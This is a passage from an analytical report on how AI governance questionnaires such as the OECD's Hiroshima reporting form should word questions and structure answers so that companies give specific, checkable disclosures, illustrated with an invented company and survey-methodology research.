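Companies withhold some details because competitors could use them. Dyer and colleagues sorted the text of annual reports by subject and found that the passages on intellectual property and research were the least specific, which they attribute to companies hiding their plans from rivals. Kellogg Insight's *Investors Prefer It When Corporations Are Specific about the Risk They Face* (2017) describes research by Hope, Hu and Lu on nearly 15,000 annual reports, which found that more specific risk factors were associated with more trading and more accurate forecasts by analysts. But Hu warned executives that too much detail could give competitors useful information or make investors think the company was too risky.

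AI companies also have a security reason for secrecy, because a list of the attacks that worked on a model could help the next attacker, at least until the company has fixed the weaknesses. Rewording a public question can't remove this risk, but a confidential channel can limit the details to the people allowed to use it. For example, Brackwater could show a regulator the prompts its model failed on and publish only how many there were.

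Companies may also copy published text to avoid internal approval. Engineers, lawyers and the press office may all have to approve a new sentence about testing, but text from the company's website is already approved. The evidence for this is indirect. McClane found that companies selling shares for the first time paid on average about $65,000 less in legal fees when they used 10% more boilerplate, though the sale was no quicker. The need for approval would also help to explain why some of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed mostly reused published material. A form can reduce the approval work by asking for facts that the company already records, such as dates and numbers of testers, but a careful company will still have a lawyer read the answer.

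One report may also have several audiences. A customer wants to know whether a product is safe to buy, a researcher wants the test method, and a journalist or an investor's lawyer may be looking for an admission. A drafter with all these readers in mind will tend to write answers that none of them can use against the company. The organisation that runs the questionnaire can help by stating who each question is for or by asking for some answers in private, but it can't control who reads a public answer.

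### Unclear questions and missing facts

Sometimes the person drafting an answer doesn't know what the question is meant to find out, so the safest approach is to look at what others wrote. The companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed often complained that they didn't know a question's purpose. This is the cause that better wording can most easily remove.

Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard studied what 3,000 companies wrote about Covid-19 in their filings from 2020 to 2023 and found "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures, according to the law firm Allen Matkins. Like Covid-19 in 2020, AI governance is a new subject for most companies, so the first published reports may become templates for later ones, which would be useful if the early reports were good. An organisation that publishes a sample answer should expect companies to copy it, and should make the sample depend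 on facts that each company has to supply for itself.

A company may also be vague because it has no facts to give. It may not have run the test, or may not have kept a record of it. McClane prefers an explanation of boilerplate that allows for this. He argues that companies use it instead of producing information, either to obscure something sensitive or to avoid doing all the checks they should have done, which could leave them without the facts. A questionnaire cannot supply facts that do not exist, but it can show that they are missing by asking for a date or a number instead of a general description.

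### The case for general answers

Companies have good arguments for giving general answers. A large company may test hundreds of products in different ways, so a general sentence may be the only one true of all of them. Precise descriptions also go out of date. If Brackwater writes that its red team has eleven people and three of them leave, its published answer becomes wrong even though it was true when written.

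Standard wording can be informative too. McClane describes an argument by legal scholars that a phrase acquires a settled meaning when many companies use it, so experienced readers understand it at once. A specific list can mislead, because readers may assume that anything missing from it is not a risk. Companies also object when readers treat a warning about the future as a report on the present. In a case about Yum! Brands, an appeals court described such warnings as "inherently prospective in nature", according to a Mondaq article on risk factors.

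Being candid can also put a company at a disadvantage. Brackwater's Answer D contains a failure rate of 2.6%, which a journalist could put in a headline. A competitor that wrote Answer A has given the journalist no figure to report, even if its model fails three times as often. A responsible board could reasonably decide not to publish its figure until competitors publish theirs. Under a voluntary scheme, it could also decide not to take part, so an organiser who insists on detail may get excellent reports from far fewer companies.

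These arguments are strongest for questions about company-wide policy or the future, and much weaker for questions about past events. The number of people who tested Heron 3 in February 2025 will not go out of date, and a standard phrase can't express it. Brackwater might be justified in keeping the number secret, but it could then write that it was withholding it and why.

An AI questionnaire could also have one place for standard statements such as "we comply with applicable laws", so that the other answers can cover what differs between companies. Similarly, Paul Atkins, the SEC chair, has suggested that companies or the SEC keep a general list of common risks outside the annual report, according to Mondaq.

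| Cause | Remedy that could reach it | Can a better form cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise facts increase the risk of a lawsuit | Penalty for vague or missing answers, as well as for false ones | No |
| General warnings seem to give more protection | Format: one shared place for standard statements | Partly |
| The question does not matter to the company | Format: opening questions that filter the rest, and "does not apply" with a reason | Mostly |
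| Details would help competitors or attackers | Confidential channel | No, for public answers |
| New text needs internal approval | Format: questions about facts the company already records | Partly |
| One answer has several audiences | Wording that names the intended reader, and a confidential channel for some answers | Partly |
| The company does not understand the question | Wording, then follow-up | Yes |
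| Competitors do not publish the same figure | Penalty for missing answers, applied to all of them | No |
| The company has no facts to report | None, though follow-up can expose the gap | No |

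## How should a question be worded?

Rewording a question can remove confusion and make omissions obvious, but it won't change a company's legal risks. Each question should cover one thing, identify the model and the period, and request facts that the company probably has on record. This advice is based on research on how people answer questions and a smaller body of work on how companies do.

### Four steps, spread over several departments

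In 1984 the psychologist Roger Tourangeau divided answering a survey question into four steps. A person works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, judges whether it is good enough, and gives a reply, sometimes after adjusting it to make a better impression. If a survey asks how often you saw a doctor last year, you might wonder whether a dentist counts, forget a visit, decide that "about three" is close enough, or round down because you don't want to seem ill. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) describes a similar sequence for questions about attitudes.

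Another psychologist, Jon Krosnick, argued that people often cut these steps short. When a good answer would take a lot of effort, some settle for an acceptable one, which he called satisficing. They may search their memory only briefly, or skip the search and pick whatever looks reasonable, such as the first plausible option on a list. They may also agree with whatever the question suggests. Krosnick expected more satisficing on difficult questions and among people with little reason to care about the survey.

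A company has to get through the same four steps, but according to *Data Collection Methods in Establishment Surveys*, its knowledge may be spread unevenly among several people, and much of it is likely to be in records. Willimack and Nichols, both of the US Census Bureau, therefore added organisational steps to Tourangeau's four in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*. The company decides what to record before anyone reads a question. It then picks someone to fill in the form and decides how urgent the job is, and at the end someone senior may have to release the answers. Willimack and Nichols developed this model from visits to 30 large US companies in the late 1990s. They chose the companies by judgment, so the visits show what can go wrong but not how often.

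Some staff misunderstood which part of the company a form covered. Nearly all those Willimack and Nichols met went by the name and address on the mailing label, whatever the Census Bureau had intended. When two companies had merged and the label named only one of them, staff sent figures for only that part. The Hiroshima form's "your organization" similarly leaves whoever opens it to decide which parts of the company to include. When the accountants were unsure what a term meant, they assumed the definition in the standard US accounting rules, which was usually right. AI governance has no equivalent rulebook, so someone drafting an answer who is unsure what counts as an "incident" will probably use the company's own definition.

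Recalling is harder because the person answering rarely has all the facts. Steinberg and Mesner (2023), in *Findings and Recommendations from Cognitive Interviews for Current and Proposed Content*, tested questions for a Census Bureau survey with 233 companies. Participants often had to collect answers from colleagues, and some did not know whom to ask. One said he would kick a question on sustainability "around from the environmental guys to whoever is tracking transportation providers". At Brackwater, the invented company, the red team would know about the attacks, finance would have the outside tester's contract, and Ines Falk would know why she approved the release. A policy manager could still fill in the answer from the company's website without contacting any of them.

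The previous return is a convenient guide when a survey is repeated, and everyone Willimack and Nichols met used it that way. This keeps a company's interpretation of the questions consistent from year to year, but it also repeats old mistakes, and staff can miss changes to the questions.

The person drafting the answer has to judge whether the company's information is good enough. When a company's records lacked a figure the Census Bureau had asked for, staff estimated it rather than leave a blank, and may not have told the Bureau. On an AI form with open questions, a drafter who lacks the information can easily write a general sentence instead. An option such as "we do not record this" would let the drafter answer honestly.

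When replying, senior staff often checked the form against the company's public filings to keep the two consistent. A similar check on an AI governance questionnaire would tend to remove new facts and favour wording the company has already published.

All of these problems get worse when a questionnaire is a low priority. The companies ranked requests from their own managers and investors first, followed by annual reports and filings with the SEC and the tax authority. They ranked data requests from statistical agencies second to last, just ahead of requests from outside government. A voluntary AI questionnaire would probably rank near the bottom, where Krosnick would expect the most satisficing.

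### The wording of version 1

Version 1 of the OECD's Hiroshima form made satisficing easy. Item 1e has three questions above one text box: whether the organisation uses metrics to evaluate risk (and with what caveats), whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities and incidents to it, and whether it offers incentives for responsible disclosure. A company with good metrics and no reporting channel can write two paragraphs only about its metrics, and the reader can't tell whether it overlooked the other questions or avoided them.

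Survey designers call an item double-barrelled when it has two or more separate questions above one answer box. Eight of the 39 items are double-barrelled, even without counting "if so, how?" as a separate question. Item 2g, on information security, has eight questions.

In *Double Barreled Questions*, Menold (2020) compared double-barrelled questions with versions that kept only one of the two topics, using two randomised experiments. Average answers differed between the versions, and at least one single-topic version was a more valid measure. People answered the double-barrelled questions at least as quickly as the others, which fits Menold's conclusion that they may respond to only one half. Some other researchers have found no general loss of quality, perhaps because the two halves are sometimes too similar for it to matter much. The three parts of item 1e are not similar, and splitting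 it into three items, each with its own box, would make a missing answer visible.

Eighteen items are yes-or-no questions, and 14 of them open with "Does your organization". For seven of the 18, "yes" would be a complete answer. One of the seven is whether the organisation uses international technical standards or best practices for AI risk management. Almost any company could say yes, since "best practices" has no fixed meaning. In ordinary surveys, agree-or-disagree questions produce less reliable answers than questions whose options describe what is being measured.

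In *Responsible AI Question Bank*, Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024) condensed 382 questions from five existing frameworks into 293, mainly yes-or-no questions. They warn that such questions can lead to a "checkbox mentality", in which a process counts because it exists, even if it is poor. Their remedy is to require evidence with the answer.

Some of the vagueness in companies' answers may come from the questions. Brackwater's Answer B relied on "as appropriate" and "relevant stakeholders", and both phrases are in version 1 of the OECD's questionnaire.

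The OECD did not ask for the name of a model, set a reporting period or request a count in any of its 39 items. It also left open how far along some practices had to be. For example, item 6d is about research or investment that the organisation is "pursuing" to reduce social and environmental risks from AI, so a company could truthfully answer it by describing a project that has barely started.

### What to ask for instead

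Organisers should state what a question covers, because small changes in scope can change the answers a lot. For two years, the Census Bureau asked US businesses whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to cover any business function. Goldschlag, of the research organisation Economic Innovation Group, reports that the share of businesses using AI was 10% in September under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new one. The old measure had taken about 20 months to rise from 4.6% to 10%, so ordinary growth can explain little of the jump.

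"Your testing" could mean the testing of every model or only of the best-known one. Two companies with the same practices could then give quite different answers, so the organiser should specify both the model and the period. Willimack and Nichols found that when a survey's dates did not match companies' records, companies tended to use whatever dates did. The organiser should therefore also ask which dates the company used.

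Asking about the latest instance is usually better than asking about the general policy. "How do you test your models?" invites a description of the policy, which is hard to check because one lapse does not prove that the policy doesn't exist. "How did you test the model you released most recently?" is about an event, with dates, staff and records. The organiser should also set the rule for choosing the event, because a company will naturally pick a flattering one. In its 2025 report, for example, OpenAI was free to pick GPT-4o as its example of outside testing. If the most recent release is a minor update, the organiser could also ask about the company's most capable model. This advice is based on reasoning rather than an experiment with companies.

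Vague words for quantities also need replacing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), a draft script for testing AI questions on businesses, includes a question on whether AI took over a small, moderate or large number of tasks from employees. The script has the interviewer check what those words mean to each respondent, since firms may interpret them differently. A count avoids this problem, but it needs a denominator. Brackwater's 31 failures would be alarming out of 40 requests and less so out of 1,200. A company can also improve its rate by adding easy requests to the test, so the form should have a place to describe what the total includes.

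Item 2g includes "How often are security measures reviewed?", which a company can answer with "regularly". A better question would be "On what dates in the past 12 months did you review who has access to your unreleased models?" A company that holds quarterly reviews should be able to list four dates.

When researchers rewrote seven questions from national health surveys to clarify their key terms, the estimates changed significantly. An AI governance questionnaire needs to define "release", "external tester" and "incident". It should make clear, for example, whether a firm paid by the company counts as an external tester. Each definition should be in the question itself, because Willimack and Nichols found that experienced staff often checked the instructions only for changes.

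An organiser should ask separately what a company does now and what it plans to do. Bogen and colleagues found that most Hiroshima reports mixed the two. The U.S. Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks and, in a separate question, whether they expect to use it in the next six months. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports current use between 17% and 20% and expected use between 20% and 23%. Goldschlag found that businesses' expectations under the old wording predicted later use well, which he could check only because the bureau asked about the two separately. An AI form could ask, for each practice, when the company started using it, which product it piloted it on, or when it plans to start. Readers could then check the plan against the next report.

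Finally, the organiser should ask what the company did not do. A list of completed tests does not show which ones staff skipped because the launch date was close. If the organiser asks about skipped tests, "none" is a definite claim that a former employee or a regulator could disprove. Steinberg and Mesner's participants wanted a way to mark questions as not applicable, and this option should be separate from "not done" and "not recorded". Otherwise, a school that has never built a model could give the same answer as a developer that released one untested. No experiment supports this rule, but it takes little effort to follow.

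### Rewriting the question about testing

Item 1c is the question on testing that Brackwater answered in four ways. The rules above turn it into eight short questions. The first replaces the general practice with one event:

> 1. Which AI model did you most recently release to customers before 1 October 2026? Give its name and release date. If you have never released a model, write "none" and go to the next section.

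Answer A ("We test our models rigorously") no longer fits the question. A company that only uses other people's AI can move on to the next question without writing a paragraph.

> 2. List every test for harmful behaviour that you ran on this model before its release. For each test, give the start and end dates and who ran it. If an outside organisation ran it, give its name and state whether you paid it.

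This prevents Answer B's "may use internal and external red-teaming, as appropriate". The company has to list an outside tester or leave one out.

> 3. For each test, how many attempts did the testers make, how many of them produced harmful behaviour, and what did you count as harmful?

Answer C would now be visibly incomplete because it gave the number of attack prompts (roughly 4,000) but not the number of failures. "The model performed well" would be incomplete too.

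> 4. What test result would have stopped or delayed the release, and on what date did you set that limit? If you had no limit, write "no limit".

Answer C also referred to "our internal threshold" without giving it. The date a threshold was set matters because a company could otherwise choose it after seeing the results.

> 5. What did you change, delay or cancel because of the results? If nothing, write "nothing".

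A company can write that test results "inform" its decisions even if it read the results and released the model anyway. If the question asks what the results changed, the company has to describe a consequence or admit that there was none.

> 6. Who approved the release? Give the person's job title and the date.

This replaces "relevant stakeholders review the results" with one person and one day.

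> 7. Which tests in your own safety policy did you skip, shorten or leave unfinished when you released this model, and why?

Without this question, a company could answer all the others truthfully and never mention the test it dropped.

> 8. How many models did you release in the 12 months before 1 October 2026, and how many of them went through every type of test in your answer to question 2?

Answer D had most of the facts that questions 1 to 6 require, but it covered only one model, so a reader might assume that this carefully tested model was typical.

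Some companies will refuse to give a failure rate or a limit, possibly for good reasons, so the form should let them write "withheld" and explain why. Others may lie. Specific wording makes a false answer more definite, but the reader still needs evidence to show that it is false.

Length is a more immediate problem. If every item in version 1 grew in the same way, the form would have 312 questions, and few companies would finish it. Many of Steinberg and Mesner's participants complained that even the existing survey was too long. But Willimack and Nichols found that the burden on a company depended much more on how easily its staff could find the data than on the form's length. A company that has tested a model properly should have the dates, counts and approval on file. An organiser would probably learn more from detailed questions on five or six important subjects than from general questions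 on 39.

### Trying the questions out on respondents

The eight questions are untested, and some probably have faults that their writer can't see. The standard way to find such faults is the cognitive interview, in which a test respondent answers a draft question while thinking aloud and an interviewer follows up. The U.S. Census Bureau's script has general prompts, starting with "In your own words, what is this question asking?" Others cover which records the respondent would look at, whether they would consult anyone, and what they would include or leave out. At the end, the interviewer checks whether someone else at the company would have been better able to answer.

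Steinberg and Mesner's interviews, which lasted about 45 minutes, revealed a problem with a disability question that the survey staff had copied from the American Community Survey, a large household survey. In a business setting, the wording made people think of compliance with the Americans with Disabilities Act, which was not the point of the question. The researchers changed it after the first round. Expert reviewers could easily have approved the wording because it came from an established government survey. "Safety" might cause similar trouble on an AI form, since a car maker, a hospital and a chatbot company each use the word differently.

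The OECD did test version 1 before launching it. According to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries took part between July and September 2024 and gave the OECD feedback. The G7 does not mention think-aloud interviews. Feedback can reveal problems that respondents notice, but someone who confidently misreads a question won't know to report it. Ema and colleagues learned only after the launch that many companies did not know what some questions were for. Similar interviews earlier might have revealed this.

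Companies that agree to cognitive interviews may be more careful than those that decline, and Steinberg and Mesner's team interviewed only 39 of the 754 companies it invited. Respondents are also likely to try harder with an interviewer listening than alone with a deadline. For an AI form, it would make sense to interview both small and large firms, and to include the engineers and security staff the drafter would pass the questions to.

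AI models may be a poor substitute for human test respondents. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) cautions that most evaluations of simulated answers have used questions that researchers had already asked, and often published, when the models were trained. On company forms, a simulated drafter also has no colleagues to ask or records to search, so a test with one cannot reveal that nobody in the company knows who has the figure.

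### Do precise questions miss too much?

Precise questions can miss whatever their designers did not foresee. Some of the companies that Ema and colleagues interviewed liked version 1's loose wording because it left room for AI agents. The Census Bureau's old AI question asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales. The Census question missed most of this kind of activity. Several early papers took the low American figures as a sign that AI was spreading slowly among companies, when the wording was largely responsible.

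Broad questions miss things too. The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European pattern to American data from early 2025 and estimated that about 34% of US firms used AI for some purpose, compared with 17% from the new, broader question. They suggest that part of the gap comes from the format, since the European survey lists eight AI technologies and the American one has a single general question with a few examples. A respondent may not think of the transcription software in the sales office unless something on the form reminds them of it.

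A question can also be precise about some things and broad about others. The Census Bureau's question left out marketing and accounting uses because it was restricted to production, not because it specified a two-week period. Question 2 in the rewritten sequence specifies the model and the dates but covers every test for harmful behaviour, including kinds that nobody has invented yet.

The form can then end each subject with an open question, such as "What else did you do before this release to find or prevent harm? Give dates." If several companies describe the same new practice, the organiser can add a question about it to the next version. But changing a question's wording makes it harder to compare years. Anyone who didn't know about the Census Bureau's new question would think from its figures that AI use had almost doubled in two months. To avoid this, the organiser can ask both the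 old and new questions for one round and measure the difference.

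## Should answers be tick-boxes, free text or pointers to evidence?

Questionnaire organisers have to choose an answer format for each question, usually tick-boxes, free text, or a field for a link or page number that leads to evidence. The OECD shifted heavily from free text towards tick-boxes when it rewrote the Hiroshima framework. The two versions cover much the same subjects, so they can be compared topic by topic.

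### What changed in version 2.0

Organisations from seven countries tried out a draft of version 2.0 of the questionnaire before its launch on 28 May 2026, according to the OECD (2026). A company now starts by ticking whether it is a model developer, an application developer (a firm that builds products on top of a model), a deployer or more than one of these. Icons beside each of the 31 numbered questions show which roles the OECD recommends it for. This filters out fairly few questions, since 21 have all three icons and a company that only uses other people's AI still has 22 to answer.

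Most questions open with a yes-or-no choice or a select-all list. The roughly 25 lists contain about 150 practices in total, and the longest, on how a company finds risks, has 17 plus "other". Question 7 is a table with a row for each of six stages in the life of an AI system, from planning to monitoring, where the company writes in the tools and practices it uses. Nearly every question also has a "Tools used / Metrics used" field, where the company can name entries in the OECD's public catalogue of AI tools.

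The OECD still put more than 20 text boxes after the lists, and some repeat the faults of version 1. Question 2.A has a single box for who can approve a deployment, what evidence they need, how to interpret the test results, who signs off and which safeguards must be in place, so a company can choose which of these to write about.

### One topic in both versions

In version 1 of its questionnaire, the OECD asked one open question about copyright: "How does your organization protect intellectual property, including copyright-protected content?" Version 2.0 keeps the wording, but companies now answer by ticking boxes. Question 9.A lists eight safeguards for training data and 9.B lists three for a model's output. Companies can write text only in the spaces for "other" and for tools.

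Some of the tick-boxes improve on version 1's free text. One covers controls that exclude data from websites known for large-scale piracy. A company writing a general paragraph under version 1 might never have mentioned piracy, but now a reader can see which companies ticked the box. Another covers respecting robots.txt, a file in which website owners tell crawlers what they may visit. A site owner could check this against server logs, although the OECD weakened the option by adding "where appropriate/applicable".

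Two other boxes are for legal claims, that the company prepares data in a "transformative" process and that its training is a "non-consumptive use" of the data. In US copyright law, a use that transforms the original is more likely to count as fair use, which needs no permission. "Non-consumptive" describes computer processing in which nobody reads or enjoys the work itself. AI companies sued over training data have made similar arguments. Ticking these boxes reveals little about what a company did with the data, and only a court could settle whether the claims are right. A company that licenses everything it trains on might leave both boxes blank and appear to have fewer safeguards.

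In version 1, the OECD asked when testing takes place in secure environments, "if at all, and how". Version 2.0 has a list of 15 security measures but no question about when, so a company that isolates one model in ten can tick the same boxes as one that isolates all of them. Companies may also skip the list and describe their approach generally under "other", as they may for the four cybersecurity lists in question 11. Anyone counting ticks would have to exclude the companies that do this, because their blank boxes don't show that they lack those measures.

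### Select-all or yes-or-no?

In a forced-choice question, respondents answer yes or no to every item on a list instead of ticking the ones that apply, as they would in a check-all question. Survey designers long treated the two formats as interchangeable. In *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys* (2006), Smyth, Dillman and colleagues randomly assigned Washington State University students to one format or the other. They made 16 comparisons across two web surveys and a paper survey, using lists of 9 to 15 items on subjects such as which campus services the students used.

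Students ticked an average of 4.1 items in the select-all lists and said yes to 5.0 in the forced-choice lists. The forced-choice average was higher in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. The difference was small for some factual questions, such as which possessions students had with them at university (6.4 against 6.7), and largest for a question on how they would describe the campus (4.4 against 6.6).

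Students also spent about two and a half times as long on the forced-choice lists as on the select-all lists. Those who took longer than average over a select-all list ticked an average of 5.6 items, compared with 3.7 for the quicker students. The quicker students also favoured items near the top, which is consistent with satisficing. When the researchers reversed the order of the lists, students ticked items significantly more often in the first three places than in the last three in eight out of ten tests.

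Later studies mostly agree, but the size of the gap varies a lot. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found that forced choice works much the same by telephone as on the web. Nicolaas, Campanelli and colleagues, in *Revisiting "yes/no" versus "check all that apply"*, repeated the comparison across several ways of interviewing people. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports that they found a gap of 24%, compared with 7.3% in a 2019 study by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. MeasuringU's own two surveys found gaps of 3.1% and 0.05%. Pew's policy is now to use forced choice.

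These experiments probably apply, cautiously, to the Hiroshima lists. A tired drafter working through 17 ways of finding risks will reach internal red-teaming first and multilingual testing last, so the OECD may undercount multilingual testing. But companies, unlike students describing their campus, have a reason to make themselves look good. Under forced choice, some of the extra yeses would be practices the drafter had forgotten, and others would be exaggerations. Smyth and colleagues could not tell whether the students' extra yeses were true either, because they had no outside records to check them against.

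For a company form, the better argument for forced choice is that it removes ambiguous blanks. A blank box can mean that the company doesn't do something, that the drafter wasn't sure, or that the drafter stopped reading. A written "no" is clear, and a false "yes" is a definite statement that somebody may be able to disprove. The drawback is that forced choice takes more work to complete. If the OECD converted every list in version 2.0, each company would face about 150 yes-or-no questions, so the OECD would have to shorten the lists first.

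### How much can a reader learn from a tick?

Boxes that nearly every company ticks are the obvious ones to cut. Information theory provides a way to measure this, in bits. One bit is the amount you learn from the toss of a fair coin. If a share *p* of companies tick a box, the average information in one company's answer is:

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A tick-box gives exactly 1 bit of information when half the companies tick it. When 95% tick it, it gives 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits. Ten boxes like that give at most 2.9 bits in total, slightly less than three unrelated boxes that each split the companies evenly.

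Another way to see this is to count how many pairs of companies a reader could tell apart. Twenty companies make 190 pairs.

| Companies that tick the box | Information per answer | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 1.00 bit | 100 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.81 bits | 75 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.47 bits | 36 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.29 bits | 19 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 bits | 0 |

If 19 of 20 companies tick a box, the one blank is the most informative answer, at about 4.3 bits. But in a select-all list, readers can't tell whether that company meant "no" or overlooked the box.

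Likely examples in version 2.0 are "Senior management oversight" of AI risk and "Conduct secure AI development and/or deployment practices". Few companies would probably leave either one blank, but this is a guess. The OECD could calculate the share of companies that ticked each one from the reports it has received, and could do the same with a pilot before launching the next version.

A box's score in bits is an upper limit on what the answers can reveal. If companies misunderstood an option and ticked it more or less at random, about half would tick it and the box would score nearly 1 bit, but a reader would learn nothing about their practices. A box that everyone ticks may still be worth keeping, because a customer may want the statement on record and a policymaker may want to know that a practice is universal.

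The organiser can often get a more informative answer by asking for an amount instead of using a tick-box. Nearly every developer may tick a box for internal red-teaming, but the number of working days their staff spent on it before the latest release would vary from one or two to several thousand.

### Do detailed forms produce more specific text?

Scientists have tested structured forms more thoroughly than AI regulators have. Many researchers now preregister their studies: they publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they can't quietly change the plan to get a better result. A vague plan does little to prevent this, for much the same reason that a vague answer is little use on an AI form.

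Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared two preregistration formats on the same website. One gave minimal guidance, and the other had 26 questions with detailed instructions. They scored 53 plans in the open format and 52 in the structured one on 29 decisions that a researcher could later bend, such as when to discard unusual data. A plan scored 0 if it left the decision completely open and 3 if it settled the decision precisely and stated that the researcher would do nothing else.

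On a scale that goes up to 3, the median score was 0.57 for the open format and 0.81 for the structured one. The difference is large by the usual statistical standards, but both scores are poor. The structured format did best where it had a specific prompt. For example, it had a question about how the researchers would decide whether a result counted as significant, and only 2% of its plans scored 0 on that, compared with 85% of plans in the open format. Neither format prompted researchers to name their software, and more than 90% of plans in each format scored 0 on that.

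The researchers chose their own formats, so those who wanted to keep their options open may have avoided the structured one. Those who used the structured format also had a chance to win $1,000, and staff checked that they had answered every question before they could qualify, so the prize or the checking could explain some of the improvement. Even so, the gains were concentrated where the form asked for each fact by name, which fits the advice to ask that way.

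The other test is a randomised trial, so its evidence on cause and effect is stronger. The ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal research should report, such as how the animals lived and how the researchers chose the number of animals. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial run with the journal *PLOS ONE*, which randomly assigned 1,689 submitted papers to two groups. The journal asked authors in one group to complete a checklist giving the page where they had covered each ARRIVE item, and put the other group's papers through the normal process. Nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the papers.

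The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained reviewers who did not know which group each came from scored them on 38 items. No paper complied fully. The median paper covered 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other group. Only the description of the animals' living conditions clearly improved, appearing in 74% of papers in the checklist group and 52% in the other. Papers in the checklist group also spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six. Of the 332 accepted papers in that group, 301 had a completed checklist, but those papers were little better than the rest.

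The two results may differ because people filled in the forms at different stages of writing. In Bakker and colleagues' study, researchers answered the questions while writing their plans, so a prompt could change what they wrote. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, researchers had already written their papers, and the checklist only asked them to point to pages. Many companies fill in AI questionnaires as in the trial, by finding passages in documents they already have. Hair and colleagues mention that a different checklist improved reporting at ten *Nature* journals, where researchers had to complete it when they first revised their papers. That comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that a checklist may do more when the author still has to change the text.

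### What an evidence field can do

In an evidence field, respondents say where to find the proof of their answer. The page numbers in the *PLOS ONE* trial were an evidence field, and they didn't help much because nobody opened the pages. The same could easily happen with the Hiroshima framework, where OECD staff confirm that links open but don't assess the linked material.

The evidence field still helps anyone who wants to check an answer. It can cut an afternoon of searching to a few minutes, and it makes missing evidence obvious, because a company with no document has to leave the field empty or say it has none. A drafter who has to find the test report may also notice that it doesn't quite support the answer.

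An evidence field works best when it comes with a claim and cannot replace it. Anthropic's bare links in the first round gave readers a document to search but no claim to check. For Brackwater, the invented company, a better entry might look like this:

This invented answer points to its evidence: "An outside firm sent 1,200 requests for help with cyberattacks to our model Heron 3 between 3 and 21 February 2025 and counted 31 failures. The evidence is on page 4 of Annex B in the public Heron 3 system card, version of 18 March 2025."

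The version matters because a company can edit a web page after submitting the form. The word "public" matters because many of the best records are private. A company with no public document to cite could instead write "available to regulators" or "no document exists". The form could also store a copy of each public document, so the evidence remains available if the company redesigns its website.

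The OECD asks for links in a few places in version 2.0, but they would be more useful if it asked for one for each model and each tick. Question 15.A lists kinds of information, such as the results of red-teaming, and the company ticks those it has published "for any of your AI products". A company with one thorough system card can therefore tick the whole list, even if it has released ten other models without one. Requiring a link for each model and each tick would prevent this. The tools field provides even weaker evidence, because the name of a testing tool, or a metric without a score, shows what the company used but not what it found.

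### "Not applicable" and no answer at all

A company can avoid answering in any of these formats by deciding that the question doesn't apply to it. New York City has had this problem with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

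The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule people. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process, and neither has to tell the city which description it chose.

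For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for evidence of compliance on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have used a tool the law regulates, may not have heard of the law, may have decided it did not cover them, or may have done the audit without publishing it. The researchers could therefore count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law, which they called "null compliance".

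The published audits may not be typical either. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects one group with how often it selects the most favoured group, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion may explain these results, since employers with bad results could find a reason not to publish.

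The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published the latest review of how New York City enforces its AI hiring law in December 2025. The Comptroller judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right agency. The city agency has agreed to most of the recommended changes, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

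Better enforcement would help with the audits that employers publish, but employers that publish nothing would still be hard to judge. New York could require every employer above a certain size to file a short statement saying whether it uses software to score or rank candidates. An employer that does but considers itself exempt would also say which part of the definition it doesn't meet and why. A job applicant who had received an automated score could then show that a "no" was false.

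The same loophole exists in version 2.0. Many questions include a "Not applicable" option, and the OECD doesn't require a reason for choosing it. Question 4, on rewards for people who report risks, has no box for companies without such a programme, so a large developer without one will probably tick "Not applicable". If a company has nothing to link to in the follow-up, the OECD instructs it to write "Not applicable" there too. Readers can't distinguish these companies from ones to which the question is irrelevant. Ticking the box can also save work, because a company that ticks it in question 6, on working with outside groups, skips the written description. The OECD did better in question 14.A, on controls for AI agents, where a company can tick "Not currently implemented".

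Each company ticks its role at the start, so the OECD can already spot "not applicable" answers that don't fit that role. If a company says it develops models but marks a question about its training data sources "not applicable", the online form could require a reason. An organiser should also publish blanks as "no answer" rather than omit them.

### Comparable answers or more participants?

The OECD says in its press release that participants in version 2.0 will provide "comparable information". It also wants to attract more small and medium-sized firms, which may conflict with the first aim. Tick-boxes seem to serve both aims because they are quick to fill in and easy to count.

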